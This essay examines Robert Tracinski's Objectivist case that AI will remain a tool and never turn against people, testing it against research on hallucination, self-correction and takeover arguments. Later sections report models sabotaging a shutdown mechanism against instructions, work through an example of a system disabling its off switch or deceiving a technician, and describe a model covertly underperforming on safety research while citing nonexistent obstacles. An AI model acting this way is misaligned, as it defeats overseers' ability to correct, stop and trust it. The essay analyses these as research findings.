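# Robert Tracinski on artificial intelligence: why he doubts both the hype and the doom

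## Who Robert Tracinski is and the philosophy behind his view of AI

Robert Tracinski is an American essayist and political commentator who writes from the philosophy of Ayn Rand (1905–1982), the Russian-born novelist best known for *The Fountainhead* and *Atlas Shrugged*. He is a senior fellow of the Atlas Society, an organisation that promotes Rand's ideas. In talks and essays between 2021 and 2023, he argued that artificial intelligence is a powerful tool and will stay one. He said it would make people far more productive but would not replace human thought, because a machine has no contact of its own with the world, no needs and no power to choose. For the same reasons, he dismissed the fear that AI systems will one day turn against their makers.

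Most of the recent argument about AI concerns large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to continue it, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Tracinski talks most about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Some researchers think that more capable successors could pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In The Atlas Society's *The Romance of Industry*, a reprint of his essay on the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Tracinski counts "existential risk" among the slogans of an anti-progress mindset and writes that it "inflates every potential risk up to an apocalypse". He says there are good arguments for that charge but does not give them in the essay. The case he does make rests on his view of what a mind is.

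### From politics to technology

Tracinski studied philosophy at the University of Chicago and has training in classics. He calls himself a semi-professional philosopher, since he earns his living as a columnist, mostly on politics. According to The Atlas Society's undated biography, *Robert Tracinski*, he has worked as a writer, lecturer and commentator for more than 25 years. He edits *Symposium*, a journal of political liberalism, writes a column for the magazine *Discourse* and publishes a newsletter, *The Tracinski Letter*. He also wrote *So Who Is John Galt, Anyway?*, a reader's guide to *Atlas Shrugged*. A shorter biography at the online magazine Quillette also lists *Symposium*, the newsletter and his Atlas Society fellowship. His author page at The Federalist, a conservative web magazine, adds that he has been published in dozens of newspapers and has appeared on talk shows such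 as Rush Limbaugh's. He is not an engineer, and he says much more about what thinking is for than about how a neural network learns.

Tracinski began covering technology as a subject of its own in 2016, when he pitched and started RealClearFuture, a website about technologies that might arrive in five, ten or fifteen years. He did it "to save my sanity during the 2016 election", he said on a 2022 panel (The Atlas Society, *GALA 2022 Objectivism & Technological Trends Panel*, 2023). He recalled that when he wrote about politics, everything was going badly and he kept wondering why people never learn, while in technology there was always some amazing new thing and probably another on its way. The work gave him "a much greater sense of optimism about the future".

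That is a good reason to change one's reading habits but a weaker one for expecting things to go well, since a writer who covers inventions instead of elections will naturally hear more from inventors and less about fights. Tracinski did notice that the inventors' forecasts often failed. Around 2015 and 2016, he recalled, people were promising self-driving cars by 2018, and one writer expected every truck driver in the country to be out of work within two to ten years. Neither prediction had come close to happening by the time of the panel. His explanation was that progress comes from many people working separately on hard problems, so nobody can say in advance which of them will succeed.

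Tracinski's hopefulness is also philosophical. He traces the fear of new technology to an old suspicion of the mind, found in the story of Adam and Eve and the tree of knowledge. His favourite examples come from the Pessimists Archive, where the writer Louis Anslow collects past panics over such things as the bicycle, the paperback novel and the crossword puzzle. In *The Free Market Futurist*, his newsletter about progress, Tracinski recommends Anslow's work alongside Jason Crawford's *The Roots of Progress* and James Pethokoukis's *Faster, Please!* He answers the fear with what he calls Prometheanism, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. He quotes his own earlier article: "The power of human reason is our distinctive natural endowment". In this view, reason is the real divine fire. The old panics do show that people overreact to novelty. But a collection of false alarms leaves out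 the alarms that proved right, such as those over asbestos and leaded petrol, so it cannot show whether the alarm about AI is justified.

### What he has said about AI, and when

Tracinski was asking whether machines could want or choose anything well before ChatGPT. On 3 November 2016, the podcast Becoming An Ayn Rand Hero published *Adapting to the Future with Robert Tracinski*, an interview from his time at RealClearFuture. Its listed topics include the future of office work with AI and the question "Can AI have volition and motivation?" He had already written about the automation of white-collar jobs in an article called "We Are All Obsolete Now", which he said in 2021 was eight or ten years old.

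The fullest early record of Tracinski's views on AI is The Atlas Society's *Are the Robots Going to Take Our Jobs?* (2021), a talk given on the audio app Clubhouse on 7 December 2021. The gala panel followed in 2022, and the Atlas Society posted its transcript on 20 February 2023. By then *Discourse* had run his main essay, "Why Robots Won't Eat Us". He summarised that essay at length in *Robert Tracinski on Causation, Robots, and AI* (Schofield and Lindeskog, 2023), an episode of the podcast *The Secular Foxhole* recorded on 17 February 2023. His essay on Andreessen came later, since Andreessen's manifesto dates from October 2023.

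A program called Alitu generated the podcast transcript, which is full of errors. It renders Ayn Rand as "Iron rand" and, at one point, the title of her essay "Causality Versus Duty" as "Causality versus 2d". The Clubhouse transcript is about as bad. Tracinski's argument is easy to follow in both, but an odd word in either may not be his.

ChatGPT had been public for eleven weeks when Tracinski spoke with Schofield and Lindeskog. Programs that write and run code for hours on their own were not yet common, so his remarks are not evidence of what he thinks of such programs now. His position also seems to have changed between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 he named three things that people have and machines lack: consciousness (by which he meant a direct connection to reality), volition, and motivation. He allowed that engineers might overcome the lack of consciousness. In 2023 he gave the same list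 and said that machines "really can't have" any of the three "by their very nature". He did not explain the change. It may only reflect the looseness of live conversation, but the later claim is much stronger and needs more support.

### The Objectivist ideas he applies to AI

Rand's philosophy, Objectivism, grounds knowledge in observation, and ethics in what a living being needs to survive and flourish. Tracinski said in 2021 that she never wrote much about computers, which were very new late in her life. He draws instead on her account of what a mind does for the creature that has it.

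Objectivists hold that people gain knowledge by looking at particular things, noticing what they have in common and forming abstract ideas from them. They call this ability conceptual consciousness, and Tracinski told the 2022 panel that robots would not be capable of it "in the way we are." In his history of the subject, he criticizes Plato above all. In Plato's image of the cave, ordinary people take shadows on a wall for real things, while the philosopher turns round and sees a truer world behind them. Tracinski thinks Plato took this idea from religion, in which only priests had access to a secret reality, and that it has held philosophy back ever since.

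He has a related complaint about how philosophers use the word "problem". When they speak of the problem of free will, or the problem of universals (how one general idea can apply to many different things), he thinks they are refusing to accept something plainly real until they can explain it. He would have them start from the fact that people do generalise, well enough to have reshaped the world around them, and then find out how. This is a sensible rule, and it applies to Tracinski too. If a machine visibly does something that a theory of the mind rules out for machines, then by his own standard he should reject the theory.

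Tracinski also sees observation as something a body does. When his children were infants, he read about how babies learn to see and was struck by how much depends on movement. A baby has to move itself, rather than be moved, to learn how the look of things changes with its position. A program on a server instead gets the data its developers feed it, and Tracinski regards that as a radically different way of being connected to the world.

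A baby makes the effort because it is hungry or cold or curious, and Rand's ethics also starts from need. Tracinski considers her essay "Causality Versus Duty", from the collection *Philosophy: Who Needs It*, one of the most essential things she wrote. On his reading, a duty is a "must" with no earthly "why". In the religious version God commands it, and in the modern version society takes God's place by agreeing on it. Rand replaces duty with cause and effect. A person chooses a goal, and the facts determine what it will take to reach it. She cites an old Spanish proverb in which God says "take what you want and pay for it". Someone who wants to be rich and famous without knowing what that requires or what such a life would be like has not yet made a rational choice.

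In this view, morality is a body of knowledge about causes. People want to live and be happy, and a human life requires certain actions, such as growing food, building shelter and thinking, so people ought to do those things. Tracinski derives rights in the same way. People need freedom to do what survival requires, and he says the word "right" refers to this causal link between freedom and survival.

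He believes the argument also answers David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who observed that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. Tracinski says the gap disappears when seen from the right angle. A follower of Hume would still object. The facts can tell a person who wants to live what to do, which Hume need not deny, but they do not show that anyone ought to want to live. Tracinski comes close to granting this when he says that in the end "you make a choice of what you want to achieve".

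A different gap matters more for the argument about AI. If Rand is entirely right about where human values come from, she has explained how living things come to care about anything. It does not follow that only living things can have goals, or that a machine could not come to pursue some end by another route. Tracinski's argument needs that further claim, and "Causality Versus Duty", at least as he recounts it, does not establish it.

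He built a course around the essay, "The Prophet of Causation," whose title comes from Rand's remark that the rational man is a disciple of causation. Tracinski reasoned that if her readers are the disciples, she must be the prophet. He planned ten classes over Zoom, one every two weeks from 28 February 2023, starting with what causation is and going on to the mind, human nature, ethics, politics, property rights and art. He told Schofield and Lindeskog that he aimed less to add to Rand's philosophy than to look at all of it from one angle, though he expected to work out new points on volition and property. One of the main themes was to be that human consciousness is a biological function, which has to be understood, like the heart or the liver, by asking what it does to keep a human being alive.

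Tracinski answers that people "need to think in order to live". Those who misread their surroundings may walk off a cliff, meet a lion or, in modern conditions, put their savings into a Ponzi scheme. "Motivated reasoning" usually means arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. Tracinski agrees that this is a vice, but says that in a larger sense all reasoning has a motive, because people need to find out what is true. His argument leaves out that the wish to stay loyal to a party or a church also comes from human needs, and that this wish is what distorts people's reasoning. So needs can lead people away from the facts as well as towards them. Still, needs give people some reason to start thinking, and Tracinski cannot see what would do that for a computer. In 2021 he said his question is "not just why can't a machine think, but why would it think".

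Objectivists regard thinking as voluntary, so wanting the truth is not enough to reach it; a person must also choose to think. For Tracinski, volition is above all the power to direct, stop and correct one's own thinking, which he calls the power of "no". Everyone has followed an idea that seemed plausible, realised after a while that it was not making sense and turned back. Conspiracy theorists, he says, have given up that power. They go from clue to clue until they arrive at the Freemasons, without stopping to check their reasoning against reality.

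Free choice is awkward to defend in a course on causation because a world that runs on cause and effect seems to leave no room for it. Tracinski acknowledges the puzzle and describes choice as one of the causes of what people do. In the interview, though, he talks mostly about what volition is good for and hardly at all about how it could exist. In 2021 he had called the question of how to give a machine volition "an enormous metaphysical mystery".

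One of Tracinski's own examples makes the ability to monitor and control a chain of reasoning look less mysterious. He says this ability has physically broken in people with schizophrenia, though nobody knows the exact mechanism. If a brain fault can take the ability away, then it depends on something physical, and it is fair to ask why engineers could not build a part that does the same work. Tracinski could reply that such a part would only run a check, without making a choice. But then he would have to show that catching one's own mistakes requires free will, when a good enough check might be enough.

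## A bird classifier and an invented footnote: can a machine know when it is wrong?

Blair Schofield told Tracinski that he had for years known people who feared a robot takeover, but could not see how it would happen when humans program the robots. Tracinski replied by explaining the argument of his *Discourse* essay, "Why Robots Won't Eat Us", to Schofield and Lindeskog. Tracinski thinks minds can do "things that machines are never going to be able to do" because machines lack consciousness, motivation and volition.

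Tracinski claims that machines lack certain features of a mind and that this lack puts some tasks out of their reach. It is possible to accept one claim and reject the other. A pocket calculator is surely not conscious, yet it can do long division, which a person can do only while awake and paying attention. So testing what machines can do helps us assess Tracinski's claim about ability but provides little evidence about his claim about consciousness. The claim about ability matters more to people who fear losing their jobs or a machine takeover, because those fears are about what machines will do.

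### The bird classifier

Tracinski uses "consciousness" to mean only direct contact with the world, through looking at things and interacting with them. His example of a machine without it is a program that identifies birds. Researchers collect thousands of photographs, sort them by species, label them and feed them in. The program learns to match one pattern of data to another that a researcher has labelled, and it outputs "a warbling titmouse or whatever". Tracinski's point is that the researchers have done all the looking: "human beings go out and we observe things, machines are fed data".

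This is a fair description of such a program, and the usual design supports his point better than his own argument does. A standard classifier scores each photograph against every species on a fixed list, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and picks the highest. If someone shows it a teapot, the probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so it will still name a bird, sometimes with high confidence. Engineers can add a check for pictures unlike anything in the training set, but they have to think of adding it.

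The labels are a weaker part of the example, because birdwatchers get their labels from other people too. A beginner learns the name "titmouse" from a field guide or a friend, then applies it to birds that the guide does not show. A good classifier can also handle new cases, which researchers test with photographs they kept out of the training set. Large language models mostly do without such labels, because in the main stage of training they predict the next word of a text, and the text already contains the right answer. They still learn about the world second-hand, from what people wrote down, and that is probably what bothers Tracinski most.

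Unlike the classifier, a birdwatcher can find out more. She can walk round the tree, wait for the bird to sing or decide that the guide is wrong. Tracinski says people have this direct contact partly because they move through the world "in pursuit of certain goals and certain needs". His point about consciousness therefore depends on his point about motivation. Without the point about motivation, it is hard to see why light falling on a retina counts as observation while light falling on a camera sensor counts as being fed data, especially since engineers can put the camera on wheels and let the program choose where to point it.

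### The invented footnote

Tracinski's best evidence came from ChatGPT's fabrications. By February 2023, users had found that it made up facts and supplied footnotes to nonexistent articles in nonexistent books. He thought this happened because its makers had programmed it to give "a convincing sounding answer" rather than a right one. He saw a deeper cause in a computer's lack of needs. No lion will eat a computer for making a mistake, and it makes no difference to the computer whether it identifies the bird or even whether it is switched on.

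Two and a half years later, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) offered a more detailed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The errors begin in the main stage of training, when a model learns what text usually looks like. Some facts follow a pattern, as spelling mostly does, so a model can get new cases right. Others are arbitrary. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if the training text gives the date only once, or never, the model has very little basis for an answer. The researchers worked out a rough minimum for the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They also asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

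A footnote is much the same kind of fact. Its form is regular (a surname, a title, a journal, a year), so a model learns to produce it flawlessly, but which articles exist is close to arbitrary. This would explain why invented references look so good, and the explanation does not depend on whether the model has motives.

Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, since most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. The researchers compare this with students bluffing in an exam. Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*)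 points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A guess then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, or 10*p* − 9, so guessing scores better than declining only when *p* is greater than 0.9.

Results from OpenAI suggest that models can show this kind of restraint. In a 2025 post about the paper, the company compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its accuracy was two percentage points lower, but it gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers, without facing any more physical danger than the older model. It was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions, which is too many for a reference work.

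Kalai and colleagues partly agree with Tracinski, since they also think people have trained models towards something other than the truth. Tracinski could add that any stake in the truth belongs to the people who set the penalties. He would be right about where the standard comes from, but a model that declines to answer when its odds are poor is still doing, imperfectly, something he thought required a living creature's needs. Having needs and plenty to lose doesn't stop students from bluffing when the marking scheme rewards it.

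Tracinski expected fabrication to decline. He told Schofield and Lindeskog that releasing ChatGPT let the whole internet find out how it fails, and that this would lead to progress. His ideal was the computer in *Star Trek*, which gives a clear and correct answer to whatever the captain asks. He used a question about the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth as an example. He said an AI system could already produce a concise summary, "but it may not be correct".

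This optimism is in tension with his diagnosis. If a machine gets things wrong because it has no needs, and by its nature can never have any, finding more of its mistakes should not help much, and if it does, the lack of needs is probably not the main problem.

### The rock and the power of no

Tracinski compares the opposite of a living thing to a rock rolling downhill. It starts to move when another rock hits it, then goes wherever the bumps send it. He thought ChatGPT behaved like this and lacked what he calls the power of no. If a user typed in the wrong prompt, it would "go off the rails and keep going".

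The image suited the chatbots of early 2023 fairly well. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and chooses each one based on all the text so far, including what it has already written. An early mistake therefore affects what comes after it, and the most likely continuation of a mistaken text is often more mistakes.

A model can, however, write that the third line was wrong and carry on from there, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that training could bring this out. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the company trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming problems, where a simple program could check the answers. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The researchers rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format, but gave it no worked examples of reasoning to copy. As training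 went on, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. In one case it stopped halfway through an equation, wrote of an "aha moment" and began to re-examine the solution step by step. Its score on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The announcement proves little, because the training text must contain many people exclaiming over their mathematics. The score is better evidence. It would not have improved so much if the model had only added second thoughts without correcting its mistakes, though rechecking was probably not the only cause. Tracinski's rock is no longer a good illustration of a model that can stop, go back and try another way, even if, as he might answer, DeepSeek has only dug a better channel for the same rock.

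Tracinski could give a better reply. He describes the power of no as stopping to put an idea "to the test of reality", and a chatbot that rereads its own sentences is not testing them against anything outside. A conspiracy theorist can also reread his notes without checking them against the facts. DeepSeek's researchers supplied an outside test during training by using problems with known answers, but after training the model had to check its own work.

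In mathematics, a machine can keep testing its work against something outside it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with an argument only specialists could follow. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Anthropic reported that November, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, that dozens of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task) had written the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

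A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the starting assumptions and results already proved. If AlphaProof relied on a theorem that nobody had proved, the checker would not accept the proof as complete. Such a theorem would be like the invented footnote, except that the checker would keep it out of the finished proof.

Such a check does a good part of the job that Tracinski assigns to volition. It rejects wrong steps, but somebody or something still has to come up with the next idea and decide whether to repair the rejected step or give up the whole approach. AlphaProof's search did this too, by trying other steps when one path failed. Its proofs did not depend on whether it chose those steps in Tracinski's sense.

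Most questions have no proof checker. A program can look up whether a cited article exists, which would have caught many of ChatGPT's false footnotes. It is much harder to check by rule whether the article is trustworthy, or whether a biography is fair to its subject. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about such questions, and Tracinski's doubts are more persuasive there. He told Schofield and Lindeskog that anyone who gets a result from Google or ChatGPT has to check it, which is still good advice for these questions.

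### What he added in 2024

Tracinski returned to machine consciousness while turning his course on causation into a book. He published the chapter "A Causality Walk for Consciousness" on 8 September 2024 in *The Prophet of Causation*, the newsletter that carries the book's chapters. Later that month, he applied the chapter's argument to AI in *The AI Doomsday Cult* (Tracinski, 2024). He blamed much of the fear and excitement about sentient, "superintelligent" machines on representationalism, which he describes as the view that consciousness is a stream of images or data on a kind of internal video screen. He traces the view's influence from Descartes through Hume and Kant to the present.

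If that view were right, he writes, it would seem plausible that a chatbot "scraping digital text from the internet" could be conscious, since it also handles a stream of data. If consciousness requires "direct and independent contact with the world", that is not plausible. He refers readers to his robot essay for the full argument, so he evidently still stood by it in September 2024. "Not plausible" is a little milder than his claim the year before that machines cannot have consciousness by their very nature.

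The results in mathematics do not count against this, because they are evidence about ability. But Tracinski again treats becoming conscious and acquiring "an independent intelligence" as a single prospect. Someone can expect machines to outdo people at most kinds of work just from watching what the machines do, without holding any theory of consciousness, representationalist or otherwise.

His criterion also fits a 2023 chatbot much better than it fits an agent, a model that works through a task using tools. When an agent runs code that crashes, no researcher has selected or labelled the error message beforehand. The agent has far less contact with the world than a birdwatcher has, but it acted and then found out what happened, which is close to what Tracinski meant by observing things and interacting with them. He would have to say either that such a machine is slightly conscious or that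 he meant something more by "conscious" than being in contact with the world.

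## A robot without needs: why he rejects the takeover story

An agent that runs code and reads the error message has some contact with the world, but Tracinski would still ask what it wants. Most of his case against an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over people against their will, depends on that question. He never set the case out formally, but from his talks of 2021 to 2023 one can piece it together like this:

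1. Only living things have needs.
2. Wants come from needs.
3. So a machine wants nothing, not even to stay switched on.
4. To rebel against people or compete with them, a machine would have to want something.
5. So machines will not rebel or compete.

Tracinski told Schofield and Lindeskog that machines also lack volition, so even a machine that somehow wanted something "won't be able to choose to do anything" about it.

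The first three steps are plausible for the machines he had in mind. A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charger when the battery runs low, and most people would say it needs to recharge. Tracinski would say that only the owner has a need, for clean floors, because a flat battery is not bad for the vacuum cleaner. That seems right, but the vacuum cleaner returns to its charger even without a need.

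The argument works only if steps 3 and 4 are both true under the same meaning of "want". If wanting means feeling a need, step 3 is reasonable, but step 4 is doubtful, because a machine might get in people's way without feeling anything. If wanting only means steering reliably towards some result, step 4 is fine, but step 3 is false, since a chess program steers towards checkmate.

### Rand's indestructible robot

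Rand made a similar point in "The Objectivist Ethics", a 1961 lecture in which she asked her audience to imagine a robot that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. Nothing could be good or bad for such a robot, so in her view it "could have no interests and no goals". She was arguing about ethics, and wanted to show that the idea of value makes sense only for beings that can die.

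Tracinski did not mention Rand's robot in The Atlas Society's 2021 talk, on the 2022 panel or in the 2023 interview. In the 2021 talk he credited Rand with a more general idea, that the ability to reason exists to serve a biological need. He could have come up with his own robot from that idea alone.

Rand's robot has nothing to lose because nothing can happen to it. A real server can burn, lose power or be scrapped, so her reason for denying that the robot has goals does not apply to real machines. Tracinski must also claim that none of this matters to the server. And even Rand's robot moves and acts. If someone had built it to lay bricks, it would keep laying them with nothing to gain, and it could injure a person standing where the wall was meant to go.

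### The disagreement with Stephen Hicks

On The Atlas Society's 2022 panel, Tracinski had to defend his view against a friendly critic, Stephen Hicks, a professor of philosophy at Rockford University. An audience member doubted that programmers would have sound ethics, and asked what would stop a learning machine from learning to destroy. Hicks took the worry seriously. He said intelligence is a power, like strength, and whether Albert Einstein's intelligence or Arnold Schwarzenegger's strength is good or bad depends on whether they are good men. With a robot, it depends on the values people code into it, and Hicks thought that was "exactly where the action is".

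Tracinski disagreed with some of this because he thought Hollywood had misled people about AI. They get their idea of it from HAL 9000, the ship's computer that refuses an astronaut's order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or from the Terminator, or from Ultron in the Marvel films, so they expect it to be malevolent and take over. Real AI "doesn't have a will of its own", he said, and its developers are building it to do things for them. He added that robots would not become smarter than people "in the relevant sense", because they would not form abstract ideas as people do.

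That last point is still in dispute. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 over whether thinking machines will kill everyone, which Alexander thinks has a 25% to 30% chance of happening. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, judged the argument in an imitation of Rand's voice. Her Rand asks "Smarter at what?" and objects that the machine perceives nothing and cannot form concepts. That is close to Tracinski's position, though this Rand grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine may have goals its builders never intended. For a takeover, "smarter" would mean something like better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning. A machine could be better at all three whether or not Objectivists would say it forms concepts.

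Hicks (2021), in *The Robots Will Free Us*, expects robots to take over the "grunt work" and leave people with better jobs, and thinks only the speed of change is new. He disagrees with Tracinski on a narrow point, which he had illustrated earlier on the panel. A firework goes off beside a road, and one child runs out on one side and three old ladies on the other. A self-driving car has no desires, but it has to go somewhere, so its software has to rank the outcomes, and a bad ranking will kill people. Tracinski's reply that machines have no will does not answer this point, because Hicks's argument does not assume they have one.

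Tracinski concluded that people should fear, or put their hopes in, those who develop and use the technology, since "the machines themselves are not the problem". Hicks had mentioned that bad governments could use AI against their own citizens or other countries. A dictator would surely like soldiers with no will of their own, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. If such a regime could never be overthrown, it would count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, and Tracinski's argument that robots have no needs does not rule this out.

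The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, drew the same lesson before Tracinski. The editor who introduces Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine. But Wiener also saw that well-meaning people could give a machine the wrong purpose. In a 1960 article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he considered machines that people cannot easily interrupt once they have started them. He warned that their makers had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

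### Why he thinks people are afraid

Tracinski argues that machines cannot want power, and on the 2022 panel he offered an explanation for why so many people expect them to seize it. He began with Louis Anslow's Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics over things such as bicycles and paperback novels. His favourite example concerned *The New York Times*, which is famous for its crossword and had recently bought the online word game Wordle. Anslow discovered that about a hundred years earlier, the newspaper had published an article describing the crossword as a terrible scourge that was ruining people's minds.

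Anslow describes how people first see a new technology as a menace and then take it for granted. Tracinski adds a third stage, in which the technology becomes "our cherished historical tradition" and the next invention threatens it. The novel has reached this stage, since parents now worry that phones keep their children from reading novels.

Tracinski thinks the old bias against reason underlies these fears, but he also gives a less philosophical cause. For most of history, little changed in a lifetime of fifty or seventy years. Only in the last two hundred years has the world changed greatly between a person's youth and old age. People who lack confidence in their own minds feel overwhelmed by technology. Tracinski wants them to take charge of it and use it as a set of tools.

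This is a plausible account of the crossword panic, but it does not fit the people who build AI and fear it. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) recalls seeing creatures in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he writes, people turn on the light and find "true creatures". Clark assumes that AI systems are like creatures, which Tracinski denies, and his company gains from making its products sound formidable. But Clark can hardly be hostile to new technology. Many who share his worry do so because they think intelligence is enormously powerful and expect machines to have a great deal of it, which is nearly the opposite of a bias against reason.

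CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* uses past panics more bluntly than Tracinski does, presenting AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a 1964 *New Republic* article announcing an age of famine and a claim from the early 1970s that the earth could not support four billion people, when it now has about eight billion. Famine is an odd example, since some alarms come to nothing because people act on them. Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which Tracinski calls "terrific" in the essay that The Atlas Society reprinted, lists starvation as a problem that people solved by inventing the Green Revolution, the high-yield farming that spread from the 1960s.

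Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, have their own list. It includes Chernobyl and the *Titanic*, disasters that the people in charge refused to believe in even after they had begun. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* reports this argument but argues that the many contingencies in the wider case badly weaken it. Both lists are selective. A complete list would show how often alarms come true, which is a reasonable place to start before looking at the details of a new one. But it could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, and even if nineteen alarms in twenty were false, a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would still be very serious.

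In *The AI Doomsday Cult* (23 September 2024), Tracinski turned from the history of the fear of AI to the people who hold it. His main target was Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as one of the gravest dangers. He called it "retreaded utilitarianism" and argued that altruism leaves people open to abuse because it teaches them to subordinate their own minds and well-being to the demands of others. His example was Leverage Research, an organisation that ran psychological experiments on its own members, some of whom later alleged lasting harm. He concluded that it had basically become a cult. That may be so, but how the group treated its members is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

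He makes a better point in the same piece about the "Rationalists", an online community where much of the early writing on AI takeover appeared. He accuses them of relying on "a floating chain of deductions" instead of grounding their views in reality. This is a fair description of the early case for takeover, which its proponents worked out before there were any capable machines to test it on. But an untested deduction can still be correct, and this one is a direct objection to the weak step in his own argument.

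### Avoiding shutdown without fearing it

The deduction is called instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to almost any final goal. His list of useful means includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

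An example shows how this could happen without fear. Suppose a library gives a system one task, to finish a catalogue by Friday, and the system ranks its plans only by how likely they are to get the catalogue finished. If nobody interrupts it, its chance of finishing is 95%. But there is a 20% chance that a technician will switch it off for good on Wednesday, so if it leaves the switch alone, its chance is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If it spends an hour disabling the switch, nobody can stop it, and the lost hour lowers its chance only from 95% to 94%. The system disables the switch because 94% is higher than 76%.

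Nothing in this calculation stands for survival, pain or fear. Tracinski is right that being switched off would not be bad for the system, but it would be bad for the catalogue, and that is enough for the system to rank plans that avoid it higher. Step 4 of his argument fails here, unless "wanting" includes simply ranking plans by their results, in which case the system does want something.

The library could prevent this by deducting points for tampering. Any penalty above 0.18, the difference between the two chances, makes leaving the switch alone the better plan. So resistance to shutdown is not inevitable, but somebody has to think of the penalty and then anticipate the other ways the machine might avoid shutdown, such as telling the technician that the job is nearly done.

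Disabling its off switch would also still not give a machine control over humanity. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He thinks the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the conclusion that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

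A simple case shows the third tendency. Suppose that staying on keeps three outcomes within a machine's reach, while being switched off leads to a fourth. If the machine ranks all four at random, its favourite has a 3/4 chance of being one of the first three, so it will usually prefer to stay on. But if seizing a power station leads to one outcome and leaving it alone leads to another, a random ranking is equally likely to favour either, so random desires give no reason to expect the seizure.

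Gallow's result supports Tracinski because it counts against the claim that nearly any intelligent machine would be dangerous by default, although Gallow allows that machines can have desires. The result is less effective against the library example, because people give machines jobs rather than random goals, and a machine usually has to be running to do its job.

Researchers can now test this argument by experiment. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere with it. How often they did so depended a good deal on the wording of the instructions. Tracinski could take that as a sign that the prompts caused the resistance, and the experiment doesn't show that the models minded being switched off. But the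 models did resist, which he had expected a machine's indifference to prevent.

### When nobody meant it to go wrong

Tracinski accepted that AI would sometimes misbehave. He told Schofield and Lindeskog that a chatbot goes off the rails because "the programmer messed up" or did not put in enough guardrails, or because somebody was poking it to see how it could fail. That was a sensible explanation in early 2023, when users were competing to make chatbots say outrageous things.

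OpenAI described a harder case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, sometimes abandoned working solutions and cited obstacles that didn't exist when they asked for help with safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. Its responses did not disclose that it was doing worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap.

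The comparison depended on the stated purpose of the work, which is hardly what Tracinski meant by somebody poking a chatbot to see how it could fail. That leaves his other explanation, that "the programmer messed up." The gap widened during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI ran that training, so in this sense its engineers did make a mistake. But Tracinski's phrase suggests a fault that someone could find and correct, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems also mostly missed the behaviour. If the phrase covers every unwanted result of training, including those the programmers cannot trace, it can never turn out to be false and offers little comfort.

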